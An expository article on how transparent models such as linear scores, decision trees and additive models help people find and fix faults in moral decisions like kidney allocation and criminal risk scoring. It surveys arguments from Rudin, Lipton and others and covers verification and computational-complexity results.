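# Linear models and decision trees as tools for debugging AI moral decisions

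## What it means to debug a moral decision

A moral decision is one that depends on considerations such as harm, fairness or desert. Hospitals face one each time a donor kidney becomes available, because donors supply far fewer kidneys than patients need. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States alone need a transplant, according to Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Software already informs these decisions by matching donors to patients and estimating how much each patient would benefit from a transplant. Some researchers have gone further and built models meant to reproduce people's judgments about who should receive a kidney first.

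Many of these researchers use linear models or decision trees, two old and simple kinds of model whose workings a person can read. Someone who doubts a decision can look inside the model for the cause and change it. Programmers call this debugging: finding a fault, locating the part responsible and correcting it. The term fits moral decisions fairly well, but faults are harder to identify. People can disagree about whether a model that favours parents is faulty, as they would not about a program that crashes.

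### Linear models, decision trees and additive models

All of these models work on features. A feature is one recorded fact about a case, such as a patient's years on a waiting list. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results into a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of the features and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. A committee can set the weights by hand, or a program can estimate them from past decisions or from pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two described cases should come first. According to *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018), the sign and size of a weight directly measure how much a feature matters. But the size also depends on the feature's unit, so a weight of 0.1 per year is the same as a weight of 1 per decade.

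A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of if-then questions about features, and each path through the questions ends at a "leaf" that holds an answer. Every case ends at exactly one leaf, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out, so a person can trace any decision back through the questions that led to it, or rewrite the whole tree as a list of if-then rules.

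An additive model (or GAM, for generalised additive model) keeps the adding-up of a linear model but replaces each weight with a curve:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose that time on the waiting list should count for nothing during the first five years and heavily after that. A model can express this with a curve but not with a single weight, and a reader can check the curve by plotting it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a version that also allows terms for pairs of features, and people can still inspect each term separately.

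These models become harder for a person to follow as they grow. In *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) use computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between a decomposable model, whose individual parameters a person can understand, and a simulatable one, which a person can follow as a whole. A linear model with 300 weights is decomposable because each weight has a plain meaning, but it isn't simulatable because nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. A common remedy is to add a penalty during fitting that pushes many of the weights to zero.

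### Transparent models and post-hoc explanation

A transparent model is one whose workings a person can read and follow without a second model to explain them. Linear models, decision trees and additive models of moderate size all qualify. An opaque model, such as a large neural network, computes its answers from a great many numerical parameters that mean little individually. Researchers explain its decisions with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards. One such method trains a transparent model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the opaque model's outputs. Another produces a heat map of the words or pixels to which the output was most sensitive.

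Kim and Doshi-Velez write that a transparent model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation, however, may not match how the model works. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2018 that many heat-map methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random parameters, so those maps revealed little about what the trained network had learned.

Repairing a decision tree by deleting a branch changes the AI's decisions only if the tree itself makes them. If the tree is a surrogate for a neural network, the deletion changes only the description of the network, not its decisions.

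Not all researchers use "interpretable" in this narrow sense. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 104,000 parameters. The model reaches 77% accuracy on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of human choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. To study it, the researchers intervene on the characters in a dilemma and trace biases to particular layers. Investigating an opaque model this way, even a small one, differs from reading a list of weights.

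### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital committee ranks patients on three features. The weights and the patients here are fictional, but the features come from the patient profiles that Keswani and colleagues used:

score = 0.1 × life years gained + 0.2 × years waiting + 0.5 × dependents

"Life years gained" means the extra years a patient can expect from the transplant, and dependents are people, such as children, who rely on the patient.

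| Feature | Patient A | A's points | Patient B | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 10 | 1.0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Years waiting | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 2.4 | | 2.1 |

Patient A gets the kidney. Now suppose the committee had ruled that dependents should not count, because counting them is unfair to people without children. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it gives dependents a weight of 0.5 when the weight should be zero. Deleting that term leaves A with a score of 1.4 and B with 2.1, so the kidney goes to B.

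The formula also shows how much the weight on dependents matters. If that weight is w, A's lead over B is 2w − 0.7, so A gets the kidney whenever w is above 0.35. A committee that gave dependents a small weight, such as 0.2, would also have given the kidney to B. The ratio between two weights determines how much of one factor offsets the other. With weights of 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life, one dependent offsets five years. The committee accepts that trade-off by using the formula, though it may never have discussed it.

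The same fault can take the form of a branch in a small tree that compares two patients:

1. Does only one of the patients have dependents? If so, that patient gets the kidney. If not, go to question 2.
2. Do their life years gained differ by five or more? If so, the patient who would gain more gets the kidney. If not, the patient who has waited longer gets it.

Patient A wins at question 1. Without that question, B wins at question 2, where B's 15 years beat A's 10. Both repairs give the same result for this pair, but the fault does more damage in the tree. If two patients have waited equally long, a childless patient who would gain 30 years easily beats a patient who has one child and would gain one year under the weighted score. Under the tree the parent wins, because no number of life years can outweigh a dependent. The tree may also be harder to repair, because a program that learns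 a tree from data can place questions about dependents in several branches, and someone has to find them all.

### Three kinds of fault

The weight on dependents is a moral fault, meaning that a factor influences the model's decision when it should not, or by the wrong amount. Two other kinds of fault can produce an equally wrong decision, but they need different repairs.

One possible cause of a wrong decision is an ordinary error in the data or the code. Suppose patient B has waited five years but a clerk typed three. B's correct score under the original formula is 2.5, which beats A's 2.4. The weights could be exactly what the committee wanted and the kidney would still go to the wrong person. Someone has to compare the record with the hospital's files to find this error, because studying the formula won't reveal it.

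The other kind of fault is one of process, where the model decides in a way that people would not recognise as their own. Suppose the committee does want dependents to count, at 0.5, but its members care only whether a patient has any, not how many. The linear model instead adds 0.5 for each dependent. By the committee's reasoning, A should get 0.5 for dependents rather than 1.0, which lowers A's total to 1.9 and gives the kidney to B. The feature is legitimate and the weight is right, so the fault lies in how the model calculates the score. Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time because the two methods agree about every patient with no more than one dependent. The model lacks process alignment, which means agreement with a person in how they decide as well as in what they decide. Keswani and colleagues argue that even a perfectly readable model can lack it.

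Moral faults pose a particular difficulty because someone has to decide what should count. Keswani and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about dependents, so some would see a weight of 0.5 on dependents as a fault and others would approve of it. Kim and Doshi-Velez hold that setting a system's objectives is a moral decision for the public and its representatives, not for technologists. A transparent model makes the weight visible, but people still have to judge whether it is right.

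A feature that everyone accepts can also cause a moral fault if it is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a forbidden feature. For example, a committee might give obesity a negative weight because it affects surgical outcomes. If obesity is more common among poorer patients, that weight partly penalises poverty, even though poverty is not in the formula. To discover this, a reader needs facts about the patients as well as the weights.

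### Reading, testing and proving

Keswani and colleagues attribute the appeal of linear models and decision trees to their potential for "computational validation", a term they don't define. In practice it can cover reading the model, testing it on cases, and proving that some property holds over all possible cases. Kim and Doshi-Velez survey ways of holding AI systems to account, and their categories include a counterpart to each of these checks: interpretable models, measured performance, and properties guaranteed by design.

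The committee found the 0.5 by reading the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives a real example, though one without moral stakes. The researchers had a linear model of apartment prices and could easily see that it would put an unreasonably high value on additional bathrooms if the other features stayed the same. They used this weakness to design unusual apartments for their experiments, and remarked that detailed debugging would have been harder with a black-box model.

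Testing means running the model on chosen cases and comparing its answers with the ones people expect. A tester can also change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Patient A scores 2.4 with two dependents and 1.4 with none, so a tester can tell that dependents affect the score without seeing the formula. Testing therefore works on opaque models too. Kim and Doshi-Velez add that continued measurement can catch small disparities that build up over many loan decisions, which someone reading the model may miss. But testers generally have to decide beforehand what to measure. If none of them thinks to vary the number of dependents, the tests may never reveal that it matters.

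A proof removes that dependence on the choice of cases. Once the committee deletes the term for dependents, A's lead over B becomes

0.1 × (difference in life years gained) + 0.2 × (difference in years waiting)

The number of dependents does not appear in this formula, so recorded dependents cannot change the order of any two patients, including patients nobody thought to test. Similarly, because the weight on waiting time is positive, an extra year on the list always raises a patient's score. Kim and Doshi-Velez give a similar example from credit scoring, where a higher income should always increase the score, and they warn that guarantees no longer hold when the assumptions behind them fail. A proof about the kidney formula covers only its arithmetic, so it would still hold if the record contained the clerk's mistyped waiting time or if the remaining features included a proxy.

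These checks alone are not enough to identify process faults. A reader can see that the model counts dependents, and a test can show that a second dependent adds another half point, but only the committee's members can say whether they would count dependents that way.

### Where the "debugging tool" claim comes from

The claim that linear models and decision trees suit the debugging of moral decisions can be traced through a few papers. Keswani and colleagues report that designers of moral AI have favoured such models for computational validation, and in the next sentence they cite Vijayaraghavan and Badea for the idea of interpretability as a "debugging tool". Vijayaraghavan and Badea had already used the phrase in the same sense in a 2023 preprint of the cited article.

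Vijayaraghavan and Badea use "debugging" in a broad sense. They call interpretability a debugging tool, meaning that it gives people enough understanding of a system to correct its errors, prevent new ones and improve its behaviour. They use "interpretability" to cover both "transparency", for models that explain themselves, and "post-hoc explainability", for explanations of black boxes. They even recommend post-hoc explanations to help debug faulty black boxes. Their argument does not single out linear models or decision trees, and a good deal of it concerns large language models.

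Vijayaraghavan and Badea next cite Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021). *Beyond Expertise and Roles* offers a framework for describing what the people around a machine-learning system know and want to achieve. Vijayaraghavan and Badea draw on it for goals such as debugging and improving a model. Someone may have these goals with any kind of model, so this work does not support the narrower claim either.

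Post-hoc debugging is also an established practice. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes an analysis of three question-answering models that used heat maps to show that the models often ignored important parts of a question and relied on irrelevant words. The analysis traced the weakness to inadequate training data, and the suggested remedies were to change the data or build different assumptions into training. Both remedies require retraining the model, without certainty that this will remove the fault. In the kidney formula, the person who finds the bad weight can delete it and calculate the new scores by hand.

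This advantage gives the narrower claim a rationale that its cited source does not provide. But people may not find more moral faults when they work with a linear model or a tree, and Vijayaraghavan and Badea ran no experiment to find out. They describe their proposals as general safety rules that rest on limited evidence.

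## Arguments for and against choosing a transparent model

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one argument for readable models in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), almost a decade before Vijayaraghavan and Badea called interpretability a debugging tool. They imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten applications that human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

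If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens. A decision tree is much easier to inspect. An auditor who reads one might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or used to live in, very poor areas. The address would then be a proxy for race. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

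1. An algorithm that takes over a social task, such as deciding who gets a loan, must meet the standards that people expect of anyone who does that task.
2. One of those standards is that somebody can find out why a decision went wrong.
3. People can find this out more easily from a decision tree than from a complicated neural network.
4. So, if other things are equal, a decision tree is the better choice for such tasks.

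The standards are hard to dispute, but reading the model matters less in the bank example than the argument suggests. The approval rates and the ten test applications reveal the discrimination, and both checks would work just as well on a neural network. Reading the tree helps afterwards, when the auditor wants to locate the cause. Even then, the auditor needs to know that black applicants are more likely to have lived in the areas the tree penalizes, which the tree doesn't show. The bank can delete the question about addresses, but it should then repeat the test, because another feature may carry the same information.

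### Predictability and changing norms

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this to *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions where possible, because people can only write contracts if they know how courts will enforce them. The essay does not link this point to decision trees in particular, but a published tree would clearly help because applicants could work out the bank's answer before they applied.

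Chris Santos-Lang, who writes on machine ethics, defends opaque methods such as neural networks because he thinks a society's norms should stay open to change. A bank that had fixed its lending rules in a more prejudiced era, for example, would still be applying them. His chapter *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* describes a related idea, in which different individuals in a society take different approaches to ethics instead of each one combining them all.

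But a readable model can be changed. The kidney committee changed its norm by deleting a term, which it could do because its members saw the term. A neural network that learns from past decisions also reproduces past norms, but less visibly. Santos-Lang's objection is therefore a good reason to review models regularly, but a weaker reason to make them opaque.

Santos-Lang also argues that people are harder for criminals to hack than machines are, partly because people never follow norms such as predictability perfectly. Readable rules can be easier to exploit. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which uses a type of linear model and cites interpretability as a reason. People can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine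 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) answers this kind of objection by arguing that if people can game a score, its designers probably chose the wrong things to measure, since a better credit score should mean a better borrower. She may be right, but Lipton's example suggests that even a large company with a readable model has not managed to choose the right measures.

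### Why an explanation can differ from the model

Rudin's main target is the use of post-hoc explanations for decisions with high stakes. Her argument has this form:

1. A post-hoc explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.
2. People cannot safely rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case in front of them.
3. A transparent model needs no separate explanation, and often it is just as accurate.
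4. So people should use a transparent model for high-stakes decisions whenever one performs as well.

Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

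Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, show how this happens with LIME, a popular explanation method. Suppose a black box denies Steve a loan. LIME fits a linear model that would also have denied him the loan, and its weights on income, debt and so on become his explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights for the same black box, because a linear model can approximate a nonlinear one near a single applicant but not for everyone.

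SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the features as friends might split a taxi fare. In Babic and colleagues' illustration, Alice and Bob share a ride that costs $20. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP approximates such shares for each feature. The shares add up to the prediction, but they don't show how the model reached it.

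An explanation can match a model's predictions and still describe the wrong mechanism. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Someone using ProPublica's model to repair COMPAS might therefore look for a race term that does not exist. COMPAS could still be unfair, because age and criminal history can themselves be proxies for race.

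Rudin's argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. Narrower statements can be both short and exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the black box can check the statement "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" by running the model again. Rudin has other objections to these counterfactual explanations, for instance that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant to make, and that the lender rarely knows which change would be easiest. This matters a lot to an applicant but less to someone debugging the model, who uses the statement only as a test result.

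### Accuracy and the COMPAS rule list

Rudin's case also depends on the claim that transparent models are often as accurate as opaque ones. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the AI safety institute MIRI, quotes the common view among researchers that decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but tend to predict less accurately than methods such as neural networks.

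Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results brought larger gains because the team could find and correct errors in the data, then refit the models. The organisers of a 2018 FICO contest asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the transparent models and the black boxes on that data.

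Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the best balance between accuracy and length:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
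- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. She also cites two studies in which transparent and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

Models with fewer factors also leave less room for clerical errors like the mistyped waiting time in the kidney example. Rudin notes that if staff enter 1% of the factors wrongly, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. With 130 factors and independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

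The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The rule list shows that a short public model can match a long secret one. The credit contest is a more direct test of whether complexity improves accuracy.

A court can also easily see what it would be endorsing if it used the rule list. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. A judge may well consider this unfair, and Rudin describes gender as an optional feature of the model. Other problems are not visible in the rules. The list predicts arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest some groups more readily than others, the model may learn that pattern. Lipton similarly argues that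 people may trust crime forecasts to be accurate but not to correct for racial bias in the data.

Rudin's claim is less certain for data other than tables of meaningful features. Babic and colleagues write that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find, and for some problems may not exist. They think this is especially likely for models trained on text or images. Rudin answers with an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of earlier examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and is about as accurate as the networks it is based on. But the classifier is still a neural network with a readable final stage, so nobody could check it the way they check a list of weights.

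Her policy proposal allows for this limit by suggesting that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives. She accepts that transparent models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from a public one.

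### The Rashomon set

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect that accurate transparent models are common. For any dataset there may be many models that predict almost equally well. She calls the collection of them the Rashomon set, a name that recalls Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best available model has an error rate of e, and people are willing to accept an extra error of ε, then

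Rashomon set = all models with an error rate of at most e + ε

A limited amount of data is often not enough to show which of several models is best. Rudin argues that when the set of models that fit the data about equally well is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. She presents this as a theory about what often happens, not as a guarantee, and supports it by noting that very different algorithms frequently perform about equally well on the same data.

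If she is right, people can have transparency without giving up much accuracy. But they still have to choose among the models in the set, and that choice can be a moral one. Suppose that two models predict whether a transplanted kidney will still work after five years. Each is wrong about 200 of 1,000 patients, and 150 of those errors are the same. The models disagree about 100 patients, and each is right about half of them. They are equally accurate, but if one model's errors fall mainly on poorer patients, a hospital has a strong reason to use the other.

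The abundance of equally accurate models helps explain a common complaint about decision trees, that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Linear models have this problem too when their features are closely correlated. Rudin regards the abundance as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most understandable of several equally accurate trees, or add further constraints without losing accuracy. If debugging reveals that a model relies on an objectionable feature, its owner can't assume that accuracy requires it, because an equally good model without that feature may exist. But whoever chooses the model has a good deal of power, and the most understandable model may not be the fairest.

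### When no correct answer is on record

Accuracy at least has a clear meaning for COMPAS, because the police either arrested a person within two years or did not. No comparable record exists of who should have received a kidney. This suggests a further argument for transparency:

1. Measuring accuracy requires a record of correct answers.
2. For some moral decisions, such as who should receive a kidney, there is no such record.
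3. So accuracy cannot show that a model makes these decisions well.
4. People must therefore examine the model's reasoning, and for that they need a model they can read.

Lipton comes close to this argument in observing that people ask for interpretability when they care about something the usual measures leave out. He writes that a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive workers, but that it is unclear how anyone would write a function that measures ethics.

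A model's accuracy on moral decisions can be measured by treating people's own judgments as the correct answers. The 77% accuracy of the small transformer trained on Moral Machine dilemmas, for example, measures agreement with the choices people made. Babic and colleagues doubt that agreement can settle moral questions. They point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it, and that we have no "moral microscope" with which to observe moral facts. They accept that public preferences can play a part, but only through reflection that also considers moral theories and principles.

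However, people can also examine the results, so the argument goes too far in concluding that they must examine the reasoning. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 patients who need an organ. The 50 black patients are 20 to 30 years old and in good health, while the 50 white patients are 50 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm puts every white patient ahead of every black patient. Anyone who sees this queue has grounds to object without examining the model's reasoning.

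The paper adds that a ranking with all the white patients first might be justifiable if it came from a fair lottery. But the odds of a fair lottery producing that ranking are about 1 in 10²⁹, so the result is strong evidence against one. If the imbalance were milder, people could not tell from the ranking alone whether the lottery was fair, and they would need to know how the algorithm produced it.

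Some questions in organ allocation do have correct answers. In the kidney formula, a doctor's estimate that patient A will gain ten years of life is a prediction, and the hospital can compare such predictions with how long patients actually live. But it has no record against which to check the weight of 0.1 that the formula gives to each of those years. The argument for reading the model therefore applies to the weights, since the predictions can be tested in the ordinary way.

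### Whether simple models are really readable

All these arguments assume that people can read linear models and decision trees. Lipton argues that neither is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of features or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Designers often improve a simple model's accuracy by engineering its features, for example by combining several measurements into one. The weight on such a feature may mean little to a reader.

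Even the weight on a feature that is easy to understand can mislead. Lipton describes a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

Size is less of a problem when someone wants to check only one decision. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, but a person can trace any single case in ten steps. Rudin similarly describes lending models made up of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal. A refused applicant needs to see only one ground that applies, but someone who wants to find every unfair rule still has to read the whole model.

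In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher of science Räz accepts much of what Lipton says but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to understand as features are added, so readability is a matter of degree. He treats engineered features and unstable weights as a separate issue because they concern how well the model represents the world, while he is asking whether people understand the function it computes.

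The distinction is reasonable, but debugging moral decisions requires both kinds of understanding, because nobody can recognise a proxy such as obesity from the formula alone.

Räz also argues that linear models and trees are readable for different reasons. A linear model behaves the same way everywhere, so if one more dependent adds 0.5 points for patient A, it adds 0.5 points for everyone. A tree divides the possible cases into regions and gives one answer in each, so its behaviour in one region reveals nothing about the others. People understand a tree by looking at its divisions as a whole, which they can do only while it is small. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly. Testing a tree therefore requires cases from every region, while a few well-chosen cases can reveal all the weights of a small linear model.

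Räz reports a broader doubt from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who holds that interpretability lacks a clear meaning and questions whether it is an important problem in its own right. Räz agrees that readable models don't all share a single property. But he thinks one can state fairly precisely what makes each type of model readable, and he does so for linear models and trees. He also argues that interpretability matters because people who want to challenge a model's decisions need to know what the model does.

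Krishnan's question about importance is harder to dismiss, because some purposes don't require a readable model. The bank in the mortgage example could detect discrimination without one. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working well in new settings or stop clinicians from making good decisions with it. Experiments can test whether people make better decisions with a transparent model.

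### Explanation and justification

Even if everyone can read a model, they may not know whether its decisions are right. Babic and colleagues base their case on the distinction between a motivating reason, which actually moves someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

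They apply the distinction to a patient called Tom, who asks why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that a list of weights from LIME or SHAP gives him neither kind of reason, because it does not reliably describe what produced the ranking or show that the ranking was fair. They think Tom deserves a justification, which would draw on considerations such as how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part. They want people, not machines, to supply these justifications.

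Babic and colleagues also claim that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, and patients trusted it because of the trials and institutions behind it. The comparison is less convincing for kidney allocation. Patients in a trial can report whether a drug relieved their pain, but no trial can establish that each dependent should be worth 0.5 points.

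To show that understanding is not enough for trust either, they describe a simple, readable and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating transplants that gives anyone who drives a red sports car a lower chance of receiving an organ. Learning about this rule would make people trust the algorithm less. The example supports their point about trust, but it also supports using readable models, because a person who read the algorithm would find the rule at once, while a tester would probably never think to ask about cars.

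Judging decisions by their justifications alone can miss their real causes. A patient might appear to be low in the queue for a good reason, such as a short wait, when the model actually put him there because he has a red sports car. Babic and colleagues compare their approach to an appeal court's, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gives and doesn't investigate the judge's private motives. But they accept that evidence of a bribe would matter. The true cause of a decision is sometimes relevant to whether it should stand, and a readable model makes that cause much easier to find.

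In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in black patients. Justifying the policy therefore requires facts about the measure and the patients as well as moral argument.

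Babic and colleagues favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions. Their main reservation is about scale, because developers of the most advanced models rarely want to replace them with simpler ones and may not be able to for data such as text and images.

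## What can be computed and proved about linear models and trees

A proof that covers every case a model could receive is the strongest form of computational validation. For linear models and small trees, such a proof often requires little more than arithmetic.

### Checking that a forbidden feature never matters

Suppose a hospital uses the kidney formula to decide who joins a priority list. Patients need a score of at least 2, the form records at most two dependents, and the hospital wants to know whether dependents can ever change the outcome. For a linear model, the check goes like this:

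1. Look up the weight on dependents. If it is zero, dependents cannot change any score and the proof is complete.
2. If it isn't zero, work out the most that the feature can add. At 0.5 per dependent, two dependents add 1 point.
3. Subtract that from the cut-off to find the band of scores that the feature can tip. Here the band runs from 1 to just under 2.
4. Find out whether any possible patient has a score in that band before dependents are added.

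Patient A from the earlier example has 1.4 points without dependents, so A's two children determine whether A joins the list. Patient B has 2.1 and joins the list either way. If the hospital ranks patients instead of using a cut-off, dependents can overturn any lead of less than 1 point.

The last step matters because a weight above zero can be harmless. If the other features gave only whole points and dependents could add at most half a point, no patient could score between 1.5 and 2 on the other features, so dependents would never change a decision.

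A decision tree of depth five has at most 2⁵ = 32 leaves, because each patient passes through at most five yes-or-no questions. If no question mentions dependents, the number of dependents cannot change the tree's decision. Otherwise, a program can compare the leaves in pairs, at most 496 in all. For each pair with different decisions, it checks whether changing only the number of dependents could move a patient from one leaf to the other.

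Suppose one path refuses patients who have no dependents and have waited more than three years, while another accepts patients who have dependents and have waited more than two. A patient who has waited four years would be refused without dependents and accepted with them. If the first path instead required a wait of less than one year, no waiting time could satisfy both paths, and the program could rule out the pair. The program proves that dependents never affect the decision if it can rule out every pair of paths with different answers; otherwise, it finds two patients who differ only in whether they have dependents but get different decisions.

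This proof does not require a transparent model if the feature is left out of the inputs. A neural network that never receives the number of dependents cannot respond to it directly, just as the mortgage algorithm in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example could not respond directly to race. Linear models and trees have the advantage when the feature is an input, or when the rule concerns how a permitted feature should count.

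### Checking that more need never lowers priority

Consider the rule that if two patients differ only in how urgently they need a kidney, the more urgent patient must never get lower priority. A linear model obeys this rule if the weight on urgency is zero or positive. An additive model obeys it if the curve for urgency never falls. A tree takes more work, because the effect of urgency can differ from branch to branch. Take a tree that uses an urgency score from 0 to 10:

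1. Is the patient's urgency 8 or above? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Has the patient waited at least 12 months? If so, give high priority. If not, give low priority.
3. Has the patient waited at least six months? If so, give high priority. If not, give low priority.

A patient with an urgency of 7 who has waited nine months gets high priority, but would drop to low priority if their urgency rose to 9. Each branch looks reasonable on its own because longer waits lead to higher priority.

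A program can find this fault by comparing each low-priority leaf with each high-priority leaf. It checks whether a patient could move from the high-priority leaf to the low-priority one by becoming more urgent, with the other features unchanged. This tree needs four comparisons, and one of them reveals the fault, which affects patients who have waited between six and 12 months. Changing the 12 months in question 2 to three months removes the fault, and repeating the comparisons proves that no violation remains.

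### How hard different questions are

Some questions about simple models are harder to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. It studies models with yes-or-no features and yes-or-no answers. The linear models are perceptrons, which add up weights and compare the total with a cut-off. The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons, which pass the features through several layers of such sums. The trees belong to a slightly broader class in which branches may rejoin.

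They consider four questions about a decision:

- Minimum change: how few features would have to change to reverse the decision?
- Checking a sufficient reason: do certain facts about the case settle the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of facts that settles it?
- Counting: if some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes?

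| Question | Trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Counting | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows as a polynomial of the model's size, such as its square. For the hard questions, every known method takes time that grows far faster in some cases, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. The labels in brackets name standard classes of hard problems. For an NP-complete problem, for example, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may take extremely long to find one.

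The structure of perceptrons and decision trees makes it easier to find the fewest feature changes that would reverse a decision. In a perceptron, a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current decision, then reverse them in that order until the decision flips. In a tree, it can work upwards from the leaves, recording at each question the fewest changes needed to reach the opposite decision. Neither method works for a multilayer network, where the effect of changing one feature can depend on many others.

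Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting is hard for perceptrons because it resembles counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit, but this difficulty is milder than it appears in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron, and can compute it exactly in reasonable time if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks.

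The check on dependents can also be hard if a linear model has many yes-or-no features with awkward weights, because it involves finding out whether any combination of them has a score in a narrow band. A weight of zero avoids the search, which is a practical reason to delete a forbidden feature instead of arguing that its small weight does no harm.

Counting can show what share of possible patients without dependents a model would accept. This share is a poor test for discrimination because it weights every combination of features equally, including combinations that hardly any real patient has. A hospital needs data on its actual patients to learn how its decisions affect those without dependents.

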